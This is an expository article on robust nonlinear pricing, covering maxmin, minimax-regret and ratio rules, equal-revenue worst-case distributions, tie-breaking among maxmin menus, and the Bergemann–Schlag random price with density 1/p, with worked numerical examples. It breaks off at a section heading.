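# Robust nonlinear pricing when only the range or a few moments of buyers' values are known

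## What problem does a seller face who does not know how values are distributed?

Nonlinear pricing is any pricing in which the total a buyer pays is not proportional to the amount he takes. Examples are electricity tariffs with a standing charge and mobile-data plans. Economy and business cabins on the same aircraft are a version in which quality varies instead of quantity. The seller posts a menu, which is a list of quantities or qualities with a total price for each, and lets each buyer choose. She needs a menu because she cannot see what a particular buyer would pay. With a well-chosen menu, the buyers who value the good most pick the larger or better version and pay more for it.

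In the standard theory, which dates from around 1980, the seller chooses the most profitable menu knowing how values are distributed, meaning that for any sum she knows what share of buyers would pay at least that much. In robust nonlinear pricing, she knows only the lowest and highest value a buyer might have, and perhaps a few moments of the distribution (the first moment is the mean, and the first two together determine the variance). She wants a menu that earns a good profit whichever distribution she faces. The economists Dirk Bergemann and Karl Schlag were among the first to study this problem, in the 2000s, and Vinicius Carrasco and several co-authors worked out the case of known moments in the 2010s.

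### Values, menus and payments

The model has one seller and one buyer. A single representative buyer is enough because one customer's choice from a posted menu does not change what the seller can offer the next, so profit adds up across customers (Hou 2026, *Advanced Microeconomics Lecture 7*).

The buyer's value v is the most he would pay for one unit, which he knows and the seller does not. If he receives quantity q and pays t, he gains vq − t and the seller gains t − c(q), where c(q) is her cost of supplying q. The numbers from here on come from two cases, both with values between 0 and 1. In the first, the good is indivisible and costs nothing to supply, and q is the probability that the buyer gets it. In the second, the good is divisible and supplying q costs q²/2, so each additional unit costs more than the last.

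A menu amounts to two functions: q(v), the quantity that a buyer with value v ends up choosing, and T(v), what he pays. They must meet two conditions. Participation requires that no buyer does worse than by walking away, so vq(v) − T(v) ≥ 0. Incentive compatibility requires that no buyer prefers an item meant for somebody else:

vq(v) − T(v) ≥ vq(v′) − T(v′) for all v and v′.

The seller loses nothing by thinking only in these terms, even if she is considering haggling or some elaborate game. *Optimal Auction Design* (Myerson, 1981) gives the reason, known as the revelation principle. The seller can ask the buyer for his value and then play the game for him as he would have played it. He has no more reason to lie about his value than he had to play differently.

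Incentive compatibility leaves her surprisingly little freedom. Write the condition once for v against v′ and once for v′ against v, add the two, and the payments cancel, leaving (v − v′)(q(v) − q(v′)) ≥ 0. A buyer with a higher value therefore never gets less. Now let U(v) = vq(v) − T(v) be the buyer's gain. Someone whose value is higher than v by a small amount ε can always take the item meant for v and gain U(v) + εq(v), so U must rise at least that fast. Comparing the two buyers the other way round shows that it cannot rise any faster in the limit. The slope of U is q(v). Since any gain left to a buyer with value 0 is a gift, the seller sets it to zero, and the payment follows:

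T(v) = vq(v) − ∫₀ᵛ q(s) ds.

This is the envelope formula. The integral is the buyer's gain, or information rent, and it grows with the quantities offered to buyers with lower values. Myerson also proves the converse, that any non-decreasing q with payments set by this formula satisfies both conditions. The seller's problem is therefore to choose one non-decreasing function.

### The benchmark of a known distribution

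Suppose the seller does know the distribution. Let F(v) be the share of buyers with values up to v, and f(v) its density. Selling a little more to buyers at v brings in v from each of them, and it also forces her to leave a little more to every buyer above v, of whom there are 1 − F(v). Mussa and Rosen (1978), in *Monopoly and Product Quality*, net the two against each other and get a marginal revenue for each value:

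φ(v) = v − (1 − F(v))/f(v).

Myerson's auctions use the same quantity, φ(v), which later writers call the virtual value. Expected profit is the average of φ(v)q(v) − c(q(v)) over all buyers. If φ rises with v, the seller can choose the best q for each value separately. If φ falls anywhere, she has to give the same item to buyers across a range of values.

If values are uniform on [0,1], then F(v) = v and φ(v) = 2v − 1. For the indivisible good with no cost, the seller sells to everyone with a positive φ by posting a price of 1/2. Half the buyers accept, and her profit is 1/4. Myerson gives the same example on a scale of 0 to 100, with a price of 50 and revenue of 25. For the divisible good, she sets marginal cost, which is q, equal to 2v − 1 for buyers with values above 1/2 and sells nothing to the rest. The efficient quantity is v, and among the buyers she serves, only the one with v = 1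 gets it. By the envelope formula, a buyer with value v pays T(v) = v² − 1/4, so the posted tariff charges q/2 + q²/4 for quantity q. Her profit is the integral of (2v − 1)²/2 from v = 1/2 to v = 1, which is 1/12.

| Values uniform on [0,1] | Indivisible good, no cost | Divisible good, cost q²/2 |
|---|---|---|
| Best menu | the whole good at price 1/2 | q = 2v − 1 at price q/2 + q²/4 |
| Largest possible surplus | 1/2 | 1/6 |
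| Seller's profit | 1/4 | 1/12 |
| Buyers' gain | 1/8 | 1/24 |
| Surplus lost | 1/8 | 1/24 |

In both cases the seller keeps half of what perfect knowledge of each buyer's value would have earned her.

### Who needs the distribution

The seller's choice of q depends on F, but the buyer's choice from the menu does not, because his gain depends only on his own value and the item he picks. The item meant for him is therefore his best choice whatever anyone believes about other people's values, so telling the truth is a dominant strategy.

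In an auction with several bidders, a bidder's best bid can depend on how values are distributed. Hou works out a first-price auction (the highest bidder wins and pays his own bid) with two bidders, uniform values and a minimum bid of 1/2. The equilibrium bid for a bidder with value v is v/2 + 1/(8v). This formula depends on the uniform distribution, so a bidder who is wrong about the distribution bids wrongly. A single buyer does not face this problem. Myerson makes the related point that the densities do not enter the payment rule of his optimal auctions directly, so bidders still take part and tell the truth when the seller has the densities wrong. Her revenue suffers, though, and on this he warns "garbage-in, garbage-out".

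The seller cannot learn the distribution by asking the buyer, because the answer makes no difference to his payoff, as Kos and Messner (2015) note in a footnote to *Selling to the Mean*.

The loss can be large even when buyers behave exactly as the theory says. Suppose the seller charges 1/2, but about 98 percent of buyers have value 0.49 and the rest have value 1. The mean is still 1/2 and the range is still [0,1]. Only the 2 percent buy, so profit falls from 0.25 to about 0.01, while a price of 0.49 would have earned 0.49. The menu for the divisible good earns about 0.005 instead of the 0.083 the seller expected.

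*Robust Mechanism Design*, a set of lecture slides by Carrasco, Monteiro and Moreira (2012), lists obstacles to estimating the distribution of buyers' values. The best posted price solves p = (1 − F(p))/f(p), so it depends on the density at a single point, which is very hard to estimate well. A seller with few past sales, or with a good she will sell only once, has almost no data, and one who experiments with prices over time may settle permanently on the wrong distribution. These are good reasons to want a menu that does not depend on F, but they are weaker for a large retailer with millions of transactions, whose problem is that she only partly trusts her estimate.

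### Fractions of a good and random prices

When the good is indivisible, a menu is equivalent to a random price, and most of the literature uses this interpretation. The seller announces a distribution of prices and draws one at random, with q(p) as the probability that the price is p or lower. A buyer with value v accepts any price up to v, so he gets the good with probability q(v). His expected payment is the average of the prices he accepts, counting a refusal as zero, and integration by parts turns it into vq(v) − ∫₀ᵛ q(s) ds. This is the same envelope formula as for the menu, so the menu and the random price give every buyer the same chance of the good at the same expected payment. If the menu never gives anyone the good for certain, the seller puts the remaining probability on a price that nobody would pay.

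Suppose a seller tosses a coin to choose between prices of 1/3 and 1/2. Each buyer has the same chance of getting the good, and the same expected payment, as with a menu that offers half a chance of the good for 1/6 or the whole good for 5/12. From the menu, a buyer with value 0.4 takes the half chance and a buyer with value 0.8 takes the whole good. With the coin, the buyer with value 0.4 buys only when the price is 1/3, and the buyer with value 0.8 always buys, at an average price of 5/12.

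The swap works only if the buyer cares only about his expected gain and the seller sticks to her announced distribution even when she would prefer a different draw. The cost of supply also matters. With cost q²/2, supplying half a unit costs 1/8, while supplying a whole unit with probability one half costs 1/4 on average, so for a divisible good the menu is strictly better than the lottery. Bergemann and Schlag (2005), in *Robust Monopoly Pricing*, apply the equivalence to a seller who minimises regret, and the random price they derive is also a menu with several items.

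### Three ways to choose without a distribution

The seller replaces F with an ambiguity set, which contains every distribution she regards as possible. If she knows only that values lie in [0,1], the set contains all distributions on that range. If she also knows that the mean is 1/2, it contains only those with mean 1/2. Each thing she learns removes some distributions and, if true, can only help her.

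Carrasco, Farinha Luz and colleagues (2015), in *Robust Selling Mechanisms*, give two plausible reasons why a seller might know the mean of buyers' values and little else. The seller may have enough data to estimate an average but not a whole distribution. Or both sides may know how much the buyer expects to value the good, but the buyer can learn more before deciding whether to buy, and the seller doesn't know how much more. In the second case, which the paper credits to the economist Gabriel Carroll, every distribution with that mean is possible.

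Given the set, she needs a rule for ranking menus, and three are in use.

A menu's guarantee is the lowest expected profit it earns over the ambiguity set, and the maxmin rule picks the menu with the highest guarantee. The statistician Abraham Wald brought this kind of worst-case reasoning into decision theory in the 1940s. In *Maxmin Expected Utility with Non-Unique Prior* (1989), Gilboa and Schmeidler identified the conditions on preferences under which people behave as if they held a set of probability distributions and judged each option by its lowest expected utility over the set. Two of these conditions are distinctive. Uncertainty aversion roughly means that someone indifferent between two gambles likes a mixture of them at least as much as either one, and certainty-independence means that mixing both gambles with the same sure outcome does not change their ranking.

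Regret is the profit the seller would have made by knowing the buyer's value, minus the profit actually made. For the indivisible good it is v − T(v), and for the divisible good it is v²/2 minus the profit on that buyer. Under the minimax regret rule, the seller picks the menu whose largest expected regret over the set of possible distributions is smallest. Leonard Savage proposed the idea in 1951 when discussing Wald's work.

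The ratio rule divides expected profit by the largest possible surplus instead of taking the difference between them. The ratio guarantee is the lowest value of this ratio over the set of possible distributions. Computer scientists have long judged algorithms this way, comparing them with an algorithm that knows the future. *The Optimality of Constant Mark-Up Pricing* (Bergemann, Heumann and Morris, 2023) applies the rule to menus.

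The rules can disagree sharply. A later paper, also called *Robust Monopoly Pricing*, applies the first two to a seller who knows that the true distribution is close to some model distribution. Maxmin gives her a single price, while minimax regret gives her a random one. But all three rules choose the same menu when the largest possible surplus has the same expected value under every distribution in her set, because regret is then that value minus profit, and the ratio is profit divided by it. For the indivisible good, the largest possible surplus is v, so the rules agree if she knows the mean exactly. For the divisible good, it is v²/2, so they agree if she knows the mean and the variance. Much of the argument over which rule is right therefore concerns sellers who know less than this.

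### The game against nature

Working out the worst distribution separately for every possible menu would be impractical. The problem can instead be modeled as a game between the seller and an imagined opponent, conventionally called nature, who picks a distribution from the ambiguity set to make the seller do badly. One player's gain is the other's loss, so the game is zero-sum. Carrasco and colleagues credit Bergemann and Schlag's 2008 paper on regret with framing the pricing problem this way, and *On the Robustness of Second-Price Auctions* (2022) does the same for a seller with several bidders.

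Write Π(m, F) for the expected profit of menu m under distribution F. A saddle point is a menu m\* and a distribution F\* that are best replies to each other:

Π(m, F\*) ≤ Π(m\*, F\*) ≤ Π(m\*, F) for every menu m and every F in the set.

The menu m\* in such a pair solves the seller's problem. By the right-hand inequality, m\* earns at least Π(m\*, F\*) under every distribution in the set, so that is its guarantee. By the left-hand inequality, no other menu earns more than this under F\*. Since F\* is in the set, no other menu has a higher guarantee. For regret, the inequalities are reversed because the seller is minimising. The proof uses F\* only to show that no higher guarantee is possible, and does not assume that nature actually works against the seller.

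The seller posts her menu before she meets the distribution of values, and randomising removes most of the disadvantage of moving first. In an example from Kos and Messner, values lie in [0,1] and have a mean of at least 3/4. The best single price is 1/2, which guarantees revenue of 1/4. If she instead tosses a coin between 1/3 and 1/2, nature's best reply is to put 3/8 of the buyers at 1/3 and the rest at 1 (assuming that an indifferent buyer does not buy), and she still makes 25/96, or about 0.26. The gain is small, but the mixture has not been optimised. Randomising helps because nature can put buyers just below a known price but has no single best place to put them when the price is random. The argument requires nature to pick the distribution knowing the odds but before the draw.

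### Why the same distribution keeps turning up

Suppose that in a saddle point the seller randomises over every price from some a up to 1. Her random price can be a best reply to F\* only if all those prices earn the same under F\*; otherwise she would drop the worse ones. Revenue at price p is p(1 − F\*(p)), so this has to be constant, and the constant must be a, because nature has no reason to put buyers below a and a price of a therefore sells to everyone. Hence

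F\*(v) = 1 − a/v for v between a and 1, with the remaining probability a sitting on the value 1 itself.

This is the equal-revenue distribution. A price of a always sells, a price of 2a sells half the time, and a price of 1 sells with probability a, so each gives an expected revenue of a. Carrasco and colleagues derive the distribution differently. They set the virtual value φ(v) to zero at every value below the maximum, and this distribution is the only solution to the resulting differential equation.

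The derivation uses only the seller's side of the game. For a fixed distribution, the expected surplus does not depend on her menu, so her best reply is the same whether she maximises profit, minimises regret or maximises a ratio. The same formula therefore appears under all three rules, though the interval it covers changes. It underlies both the regret-minimising schedule for a known range and the maxmin schedule for a known mean.

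The equal-revenue distribution also has the highest mean, a(1 + ln(1/a)), of all distributions on [0,1] from which a seller can earn at most a. If no price earns more than a, then 1 − F(p) can be at most a/p at every p, and the equal-revenue distribution reaches that limit at every p from a to 1. Equivalently, among all distributions on [0,1] with a given mean, it gives the lowest revenue to a seller who knows the distribution. For a mean of 1/2, a ≈ 0.187, so she can always earn at least 0.187, compared with 0.25 when values are uniform.

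When supply is costly, the virtual value can no longer be zero, because the seller would then supply nothing. Nature must instead make her willing to offer different quantities to different buyers. Bergemann and colleagues find that the worst cases for their ratio rule still belong to the family of Pareto distributions, in which 1 − F(v) falls as a power of v. The power is 1 for the equal-revenue distribution. For the cost q²/2 it is 2, which makes the virtual value v/2. They also trace the indivisible case back to Zvika Neeman's 2003 study of English auctions, where the worst distribution for a single bidder is a Pareto distribution cut off at the top, and the bound depends on the ratio of the mean value to the highest value.

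## What does maximising guaranteed profit prescribe when only the range of values is known?

Suppose the seller knows only that every buyer's value lies between a lowest value ℓ and a highest value h. Every buyer might have value ℓ, so the most profit she can guarantee is what she could earn if they all did.

### The lowest value fixes the guarantee

The profit from a buyer with value v is π(v) = T(v) − c(q(v)). A menu's guaranteed profit is the lowest π(v) over the range of values. Expected profit is an average of π(v), so it cannot be below this minimum, and it equals the minimum if every buyer has the value that produces it, which is possible when only the range is known.

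A buyer with the lowest possible value, ℓ, will pay at most ℓq for quantity q, so the seller can earn no more from him than the maximum of ℓq − c(q) over all quantities. No menu can guarantee more than this, because every buyer might have value ℓ. The seller can guarantee this amount by offering only the quantity that maximises ℓq − c(q), at a price of ℓ per unit. Every buyer accepts, because nobody's value is below ℓ, so her profit is the same under every distribution. This one-item menu and the distribution with everyone at ℓ form a saddle point.

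For an indivisible good with no cost, maximising guaranteed profit prescribes selling the whole good at price ℓ, which guarantees a profit of ℓ. *Robustness in Mechanism Design* (Hartline, 2026) shows that when values lie in [1,h], a price of 1 always earns 1, but this can be as little as 1/h of what a seller who knew the distribution would have earned, and regret can reach h − 1. If h = 10 and every buyer has value 10, the seller earns 1 and misses out on 9.

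If the range starts at zero, as in both running cases, the highest profit the seller can guarantee is zero, and every menu that never loses money on a buyer achieves it. Giving the indivisible good away therefore ties with a price of 1/2 and even with a price of 1, so the seller cannot use the maxmin rule to choose among these menus. Carrasco and colleagues call the maxmin problem trivial when the seller knows only the range, and they assume a known moment to make it interesting. Bergemann and Schlag (2008), in *Pricing without Priors*, keep the range as the only information and minimise regret instead.

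### Many menus with the same guarantee

When ℓ is positive, the maxmin price for the indivisible good is unique, because the seller has to sell the whole good to buyers with value ℓ at price ℓ. Buyers with higher values can't get less than that, and nobody can get more than one whole good, so everybody gets the whole good at price ℓ. Kambhampati (2026), in *Lexicographic Robustness and the Efficiency of Optimal Mechanisms*, obtains this as a special case of a result for goods of variable quality, where the maxmin menu is usually far from unique.

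When the divisible good costs q²/2 to produce and values lie in [1,2], selling q units to a buyer with value 1 creates a surplus of q − q²/2. This is largest at q = 1, so the highest profit the seller can guarantee is 1/2. A menu that offers only one unit at a price of 1 achieves this guarantee.

Now suppose the seller charges her cost plus a fixed fee of 1/2, so that T(q) = q²/2 + 1/2. A buyer with value v maximises vq − q²/2 − 1/2 and takes q = v, the efficient quantity. He gains (v² − 1)/2, which is zero at v = 1 and positive above it, so everyone buys. The seller earns exactly 1/2 from each buyer. This menu guarantees the same profit as the one-item menu, although the two share only the item for the lowest value.

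The menu that is best for uniform values does not reach this guarantee. On [1,2] the virtual value is 2v − 2, so the seller supplies q = 2v − 2 and charges q + q²/4. Her profit from a buyer with value v is (v − 1)(3 − v), which averages 2/3 if values are uniform. She earns 1 from a buyer with value 2, less than 1/2 from any buyer with a value below about 1.29, and nothing from a buyer with value 1.

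Infinitely many menus between the one-item menu and the cost-plus menu also guarantee a profit of 1/2. They sell one unit at a price of 1 to buyers with the lowest value, and the quantity rises with v in any way that keeps it between 1 and v. By the envelope formula, a small increase dq in the quantity for buyers with value v raises the payment by v·dq and the cost by q·dq. Profit therefore changes by (v − q)dq, which is never negative because q is at most v, so it never falls below the 1/2 earned on the lowest value. Pavan draws four such schedules on one graph in *Robust Contract Design*, for the mirror-image problem of a buyer who faces a supplier with unknown costs.

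Some menus with excessive quantities also maximise guaranteed profit. In Kambhampati's example, the only possible values are 1 and 2, and the efficient quantity for the buyer with value 2 is 2. The seller earns 1 from him at that quantity and 1/2 at a quantity of 1 or 3. The maxmin rule requires a profit of only 1/2 from him, so he may get any quantity from 1 to 3.

### Ranking the worst cases in order

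A seller who cares only about the lowest profit any buyer might yield has no reason to prefer more profit from the other buyers. Kambhampati (2024), in *Proper Robustness and the Efficiency of Monopoly Screening*, argues that this is an odd kind of caution. Suppose three options pay (1, 3, 4), (1, 2, 5) and (0, 6, 6) in three possible states. Somebody who rejects the third because it might pay 0 should, by the same reasoning, prefer the first to the second, because outside the worst state the first pays at least 3 and the second might pay only 2. The maxmin rule ranks the first two equally because both pay at least 1.

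His remedy is to give the seller an ordered list of beliefs about the buyer's value, known as a lexicographic probability system. She compares menus by expected profit under the first belief and uses later beliefs only to break ties. If the only requirement is that her first belief include only worst-case values, every maxmin menu is optimal for some list. If every value must also appear somewhere in the list, she never chooses a weakly dominated menu, meaning one for which another menu earns at least as much from every value and more from some. The strictest version also requires values that bring her less profit to come earlier in the list than those that bring her more. Kambhampati calls a menu that is optimal for such a list properly robust.

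If there are finitely many possible values, all positive, and each has a single efficient quantity, exactly one menu is properly robust. It gives every buyer the efficient quantity for their value, at the highest prices that keep buyers from switching to another item on the menu.

The proof that this menu qualifies ranks the values in order of priority, from lowest to highest. For the lowest value, the seller does best by selling the efficient quantity at a price that takes the whole surplus. A buyer with the next value up can always take the item below, so the seller must leave him the gain he would get from it. That gain is already fixed, so she maximises her profit from him by maximising the surplus. The same step works for every higher value. Normally a seller cuts the quantity for middling buyers so that she can charge those above them more, but here the buyers above count only as a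 tie-break.

No other menu is properly robust, because it would have to earn the same profits when sorted from lowest to highest. If it earned them from different buyers, the seller could average the two menus and raise the lowest profit on which they differ, so neither would have been optimal.

Suppose the possible values are 1, 1.5 and 2. The efficient menu sells 1, 1.5 and 2 units for 1, 1.75 and 2.75, and the seller's profits from the three types of buyer are 0.5, 0.625 and 0.75. If she drops the middle item, she can charge 3 for two units, and her profits become 0.5, 0.5 and 1. Neither menu dominates the other. Kambhampati's ordering selects the efficient one, which earns 0.25 less from the top buyer and 0.125 more from the middle one. With equal numbers of the three types of buyer, her average profit is 0.625 instead of 0.667.

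Kambhampati's ordering leads to nearly the same menu as an ordinary belief that almost all buyers have the lowest value and that each higher value is much rarer than the one below. With probabilities of 90, 9 and 1 percent on the three values, his formula for the best quantities gives about 0.94, 1.44 and 2. As the higher values become rarer still, the quantities approach 1, 1.5 and 2.

Kambhampati's selection depends heavily on the assumption of finitely many values. If the values from 1 to 2 are spaced δ apart, profit on the efficient menu rises by only δ²/2 from each value to the next, so even the top buyer yields a profit of just 1/2 + δ/2, or 0.55 when δ = 0.1. When every value in the interval is possible, the menu becomes the cost-plus tariff, which earns 1/2 from every buyer. Other menus with the same guarantee weakly dominate this tariff, and Kambhampati's second requirement is meant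 to exclude dominated menus. His selection is therefore convincing for a few well-separated types of customer, but much less so for a smooth range of values.

### Keeping the best guarantee and then using a model

When several menus share the best guarantee, Mishra, Patil and Pavan (2026), in *Robust Procurement*, have the designer pick the one with the highest expected payoff under her own estimate of the distribution. They have in mind an expert who needs approval from a sceptical superior, and they mention oil and gas contracts that must remain viable at conservative prices. The rule works equally well for a designer who only partly trusts her own estimate.

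In their model, a buyer purchases from a supplier who alone knows its cost. An earlier version, *Robust Procurement Design*, states that the results carry over to a seller's menu once the roles are swapped. For the seller, the assumptions are that any distribution on the range is possible, that she knows her own costs, and that the virtual value under her estimate rises with v.

In the example with values in [1,2] and a uniform estimate, every menu on the shortlist sells one unit to the lowest-value buyer at a price of 1. Quantities cannot fall as values rise, so every buyer must get at least one unit. Expected profit under the estimate is the average of (2v − 2)q − q²/2. If the one-unit minimum were the only restriction, the best quantity at each value would be 2v − 2 where that exceeds 1, and 1 otherwise. This schedule never falls and always lies between 1 and v, so by the earlier argument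 its profit never drops below 1/2. It is therefore on the shortlist, and no other menu there has a higher expected profit under the estimate.

The result is the uniform menu with a quantity floor. It offers one unit at a price of 1, and any larger quantity q, up to 2, at a price of q + q²/4 − 1/4. Buyers with values above 1.5 take the same quantity as they would without the floor and pay 1/4 less.

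| Menu, values in [1,2] | Quantity for value v | Profit at v = 1 | Profit at v = 2 | Average profit if uniform | Buyers' average gain if uniform |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One item | 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Cost plus 1/2 | v | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 2/3 |
| Best for uniform values | 2v − 2 | 0 | 1 | 2/3 | 1/3 |
| Same, with a floor | the larger of 1 and 2v − 2 | 1/2 | 3/4 | 7/12 | 13/24 |

If her estimate is right, the floor costs the seller 1/12, an eighth of her profit, whereas the cost-plus menu costs her a quarter. Suppose instead that some share of buyers have value exactly 1 and the rest have uniformly distributed values. The floor then raises her profit if that share exceeds one in seven. The cost-plus menu earns more than the menu without a floor only if the share exceeds one in four, and it never earns more than the menu with a floor.

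Mishra and colleagues also consider a longer shortlist, made up of menus that guarantee at least a given fraction of the best guarantee. In the example, a floor of k units guarantees k − k²/2 and lowers average profit under the uniform estimate by k³/12. With k = 1/2, the seller keeps three quarters of the best guarantee, 3/8 instead of 1/2, and gives up only 1/96 in average profit. Securing the full guarantee would lower average profit by eight times as much, so a seller with any confidence in her estimate would probably stop short of it.

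The floor alone may not be enough if the seller is also unsure of her own costs, which corresponds to uncertain demand in the procurement model. If costs are higher than she estimates, selling large quantities to buyers in the middle of the range could push profit below the best guarantee. Mishra and colleagues show that she can fix this by cutting the quantities for those buyers and leaving the rest of the menu unchanged.

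The two ways of breaking the tie prescribe increasingly different menus as the lowest value approaches zero. The profit floor shrinks to nothing, so the seller in Mishra and colleagues' procedure ends up posting the menu that would be best if her estimate were correct. Kambhampati's ordering leads her to sell efficient quantities at prices barely above cost. With values uniform on [0,1] and cost q²/2, the first menu earns a profit of 1/12 and the second almost nothing, though the guaranteed profit from both is approximately zero.

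## How does minimising regret turn a known range into a price schedule?

If values can be as low as zero, the maxmin rule does not distinguish between menus that never lose money. Minimising regret does, because the seller has no regret when every buyer has value 0, since no menu would have earned anything. Bergemann and Schlag apply this rule to an indivisible good with no cost and values between 0 and 1, which leads to one particular random price.

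### A price that keeps regret level

Suppose the seller draws her price from a distribution with density g(p). A buyer with value v accepts any price up to v, so he pays T(v) = ∫₀ᵛ p g(p) dp on average, and the seller's regret is v − T(v). As with guaranteed profit, the worst case is a single type of buyer, so the seller chooses g to minimise the maximum of v − T(v).

If a buyer's value rises from v to v + ε, for small ε, a seller who knew the value would collect ε more. A seller who draws the price at random with density g gains only when the price falls between v and v + ε, which happens with probability about g(v)ε and brings in about v. Regret therefore rises by about (1 − v g(v))ε, so it stays constant if g(v) = 1/v. Higher prices need less probability because each sale at a high price brings in more.

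The probabilities have to add up to 1. A density of 1/p between some price b and 1 uses up ln(1/b), which reaches 1 when b = 1/e, or about 0.368. The seller has no probability left for lower prices, and the chance that a buyer gets the good is

q(v) = 1 + ln v for v between 1/e and 1, and zero for v below 1/e.

Buyers above 1/e pay v − 1/e on average, so each causes a regret of exactly 1/e. Buyers below 1/e get nothing and cause a regret of v, which is smaller. The largest regret is therefore 1/e. Bergemann and Schlag exclude the low-value buyers because these buyers cannot cause much regret.

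Only this price distribution keeps regret down to 1/e. Let T(v) be the expected payment from a buyer with value v. Any distribution with regret of at most 1/e must have T(v) ≥ v − 1/e for every buyer above 1/e. Putting a small probability dq on price p adds p·dq to the expected payment of every buyer with value at least p, so the total probability required is ∫ dT(p)/p, which equals T(1) + ∫₀¹ T(p)/p² dp after integration by parts. This total is exactly 1 when T(v) = v − 1/e, and collecting more from any buyer would push it above 1, which is impossible.

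### Nature's reply

The other half of the saddle point is an equal-revenue distribution that starts at 1/e:

F\*(v) = 1 − 1/(ev) for v between 1/e and 1, with the remaining probability 1/e on the value 1.

Every price from 1/e to 1 earns 1/e against F\*, and lower prices earn less. Any menu for the indivisible good is a mixture of prices, so no menu earns more than 1/e. The average value is 2/e, so expected regret is at least 2/e − 1/e = 1/e for any menu. With the seller's random price, regret is 1/e for every value between 1/e and 1 and never higher, so no distribution gives higher expected regret than F\*, and the random price and F\* are best replies to each other.

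Solving nature's side of the game also gives the starting point 1/e. If the equal-revenue distribution starts at a, the average value is a(1 + ln(1/a)) and the seller earns a, so expected regret is a·ln(1/a). Regret is small when a is close to 0, because the average value is low, and when a is close to 1, because the seller collects nearly all of the value by charging a. It is largest at a = 1/e.

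### Why the seller randomises

A seller who posts a single price p can lose revenue in two ways. A buyer with a value just below p doesn't buy, which costs her almost p, and a buyer with value 1, the top of the range, pays p when he would have paid 1, which costs her 1 − p. The best single price is 1/2, which limits her largest regret to 1/2. Randomising the price lowers her largest regret to 0.368, because no buyer's value can be just below every price she might charge.

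A seller who knows only the range and maximises guaranteed profit has no reason to randomise, because the lowest-value buyer is the worst case at any price. If she minimises maximum regret instead, the worst case depends on her price. If she charged a single price, nature would choose a buyer whose value was either just below it or at the top of the range. If nature chose a single value, she would charge exactly that and have no regret. Their strategies can therefore be best replies to each other only if both randomise.

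A seller can get much of the benefit of a continuous range of prices with only a few. With k prices, the best plan gives each the same probability, 1/k, and sets each price at 1 + 1/k times the one before. The largest regret is then 1/(1 + 1/k)ᵏ. This is 1/2 with one price, 0.444 with two (4/9 and 2/3), 0.410 with four, and 0.386 with ten. As k grows, the largest regret approaches 1/e, and the distribution of prices approaches the density 1/p.

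The limit of 0.368 applies to the seller's average regret over the random draw of prices. If the price drawn is 0.9 and the buyer's value is 0.89, she misses the sale and her regret is 0.89. A seller who minds regret after the draw would probably take little comfort in the average, and a menu of fractions is better for her than a lottery if the good can be divided.

Carroll (2018), in *Robustness in Mechanism Design and Contracting*, is sceptical about how much economists can learn from models of this kind. Their most general lesson, that randomising hedges against uncertainty, is a basic property of worst-case reasoning and has little to do with pricing. He would like the particular form of the optimal menu to have an economic interpretation. The density 1/p has at least a simple one, since it makes the seller's revenue rise one for one with the buyer's value.

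### The random price as a tariff

To turn the random price into a tariff, solve q = 1 + ln v for the value, which gives v = e^(q−1), and substitute it into the payment v − 1/e:

T(q) = e^(q−1) − 1/e.

A share q of the good costs e^(q−1) − e^(−1) in total. The marginal price is e^(q−1), so a buyer increases his share until this equals his value for the good. The marginal price rises from 0.368 per unit at q = 0 to 1 at q = 1, and the whole good costs 0.632.

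| Buyer's value | Share of the good | Payment | Buyer's gain | Regret | Regret at a single price of 1/2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.300 | 0.300 |
| 0.45 | 0.201 | 0.082 | 0.009 | 0.368 | 0.450 |
| 0.6 | 0.489 | 0.232 | 0.061 | 0.368 | 0.100 |
| 0.8 | 0.777 | 0.432 | 0.189 | 0.368 | 0.300 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.632 | 0.368 | 0.368 | 0.500 |

Larger shares cost more per unit. Half the good costs 0.239, and the whole good costs more than twice that. The tariff works only if the seller can prevent repeat purchases, because a buyer who could make many small ones would pay little more than 0.368 for the whole good. The lottery has the same weakness, because a buyer who could ask for a second draw would wait for a low price.

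If each unit costs a constant c to supply, the seller applies the same schedule to the margin above cost, which is at most 1 − c. Her prices then run from c + (1 − c)/e to 1, and the largest regret is (1 − c)/e.

If values are uniform on [0,1], a price p earns p(1 − p) on average. Averaging this over the price density 1/p gives the integral of 1 − p from 1/e to 1, which is (1 − 1/e)²/2, or about 0.200. That is a fifth less than the 0.250 the seller would earn if she knew the distribution. Buyers also gain less, 0.084 on average compared with 0.125 at a price of 1/2, because the good sells only 37 percent of the time instead of 50.

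The schedule does much better when the seller would have been badly wrong about demand. In the earlier example, where most buyers had value 0.49 and a price of 1/2 earned about 0.01, the schedule earns 0.132, though a price of 0.49 would have earned far more. The schedule earns 0.132 whenever the mean value is 1/2 and nobody has a value below 1/e, because every buyer then pays his value minus 1/e.

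### When the lowest value is well above zero

Suppose now that the seller knows that values lie between a and 1. If a is below 1/e, her prices don't change, because she was already not selling to buyers with values below 1/e. If a is above 1/e, she has no reason to charge less than a, since every buyer would accept a price of a. She moves the probability she had put on prices between 1/e and a, which is 1 + ln a, to the price a itself and keeps the density 1/p above it.

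A buyer with value a now pays a(1 + ln a) on average, which leaves the seller with a regret of a·ln(1/a). Above a, average payments again rise one for one with the value, so regret is the same for every buyer in the range. Nature's best reply is the equal-revenue distribution that starts at a, which gives the same expected regret. Starting at 1/e would give a higher regret, but 1/e lies below the range.

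| Lowest value a | Probability of charging exactly a | Largest regret | Largest regret at a single price of a | Lowest expected profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0 | 0.368 | 0.8 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.307 | 0.347 | 0.5 | 0.153 |
| 0.7 | 0.643 | 0.250 | 0.3 | 0.450 |
| 0.9 | 0.895 | 0.095 | 0.1 | 0.805 |

When a = 0.5, the smallest share on the menu is 30.7 percent of the good, which costs 0.153, and the whole good costs 0.653. Each buyer gets the same share as under the schedule for [0,1] and pays 0.021 more, so knowing that nobody's value is below 1/2 helps the seller very little. When the range is narrow, the schedule is almost a single price of a, so minimising regret and maximising guaranteed profit lead to nearly the same prices.

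The lump of probability at *a* also has a drawback. In *Robust Robustness*, Ball and Kattwinkel (2024) point out that a buyer with a value slightly below *a* never buys, so regret jumps if the seller has set the bottom of the range even a little too high.

### The top of the range matters too much

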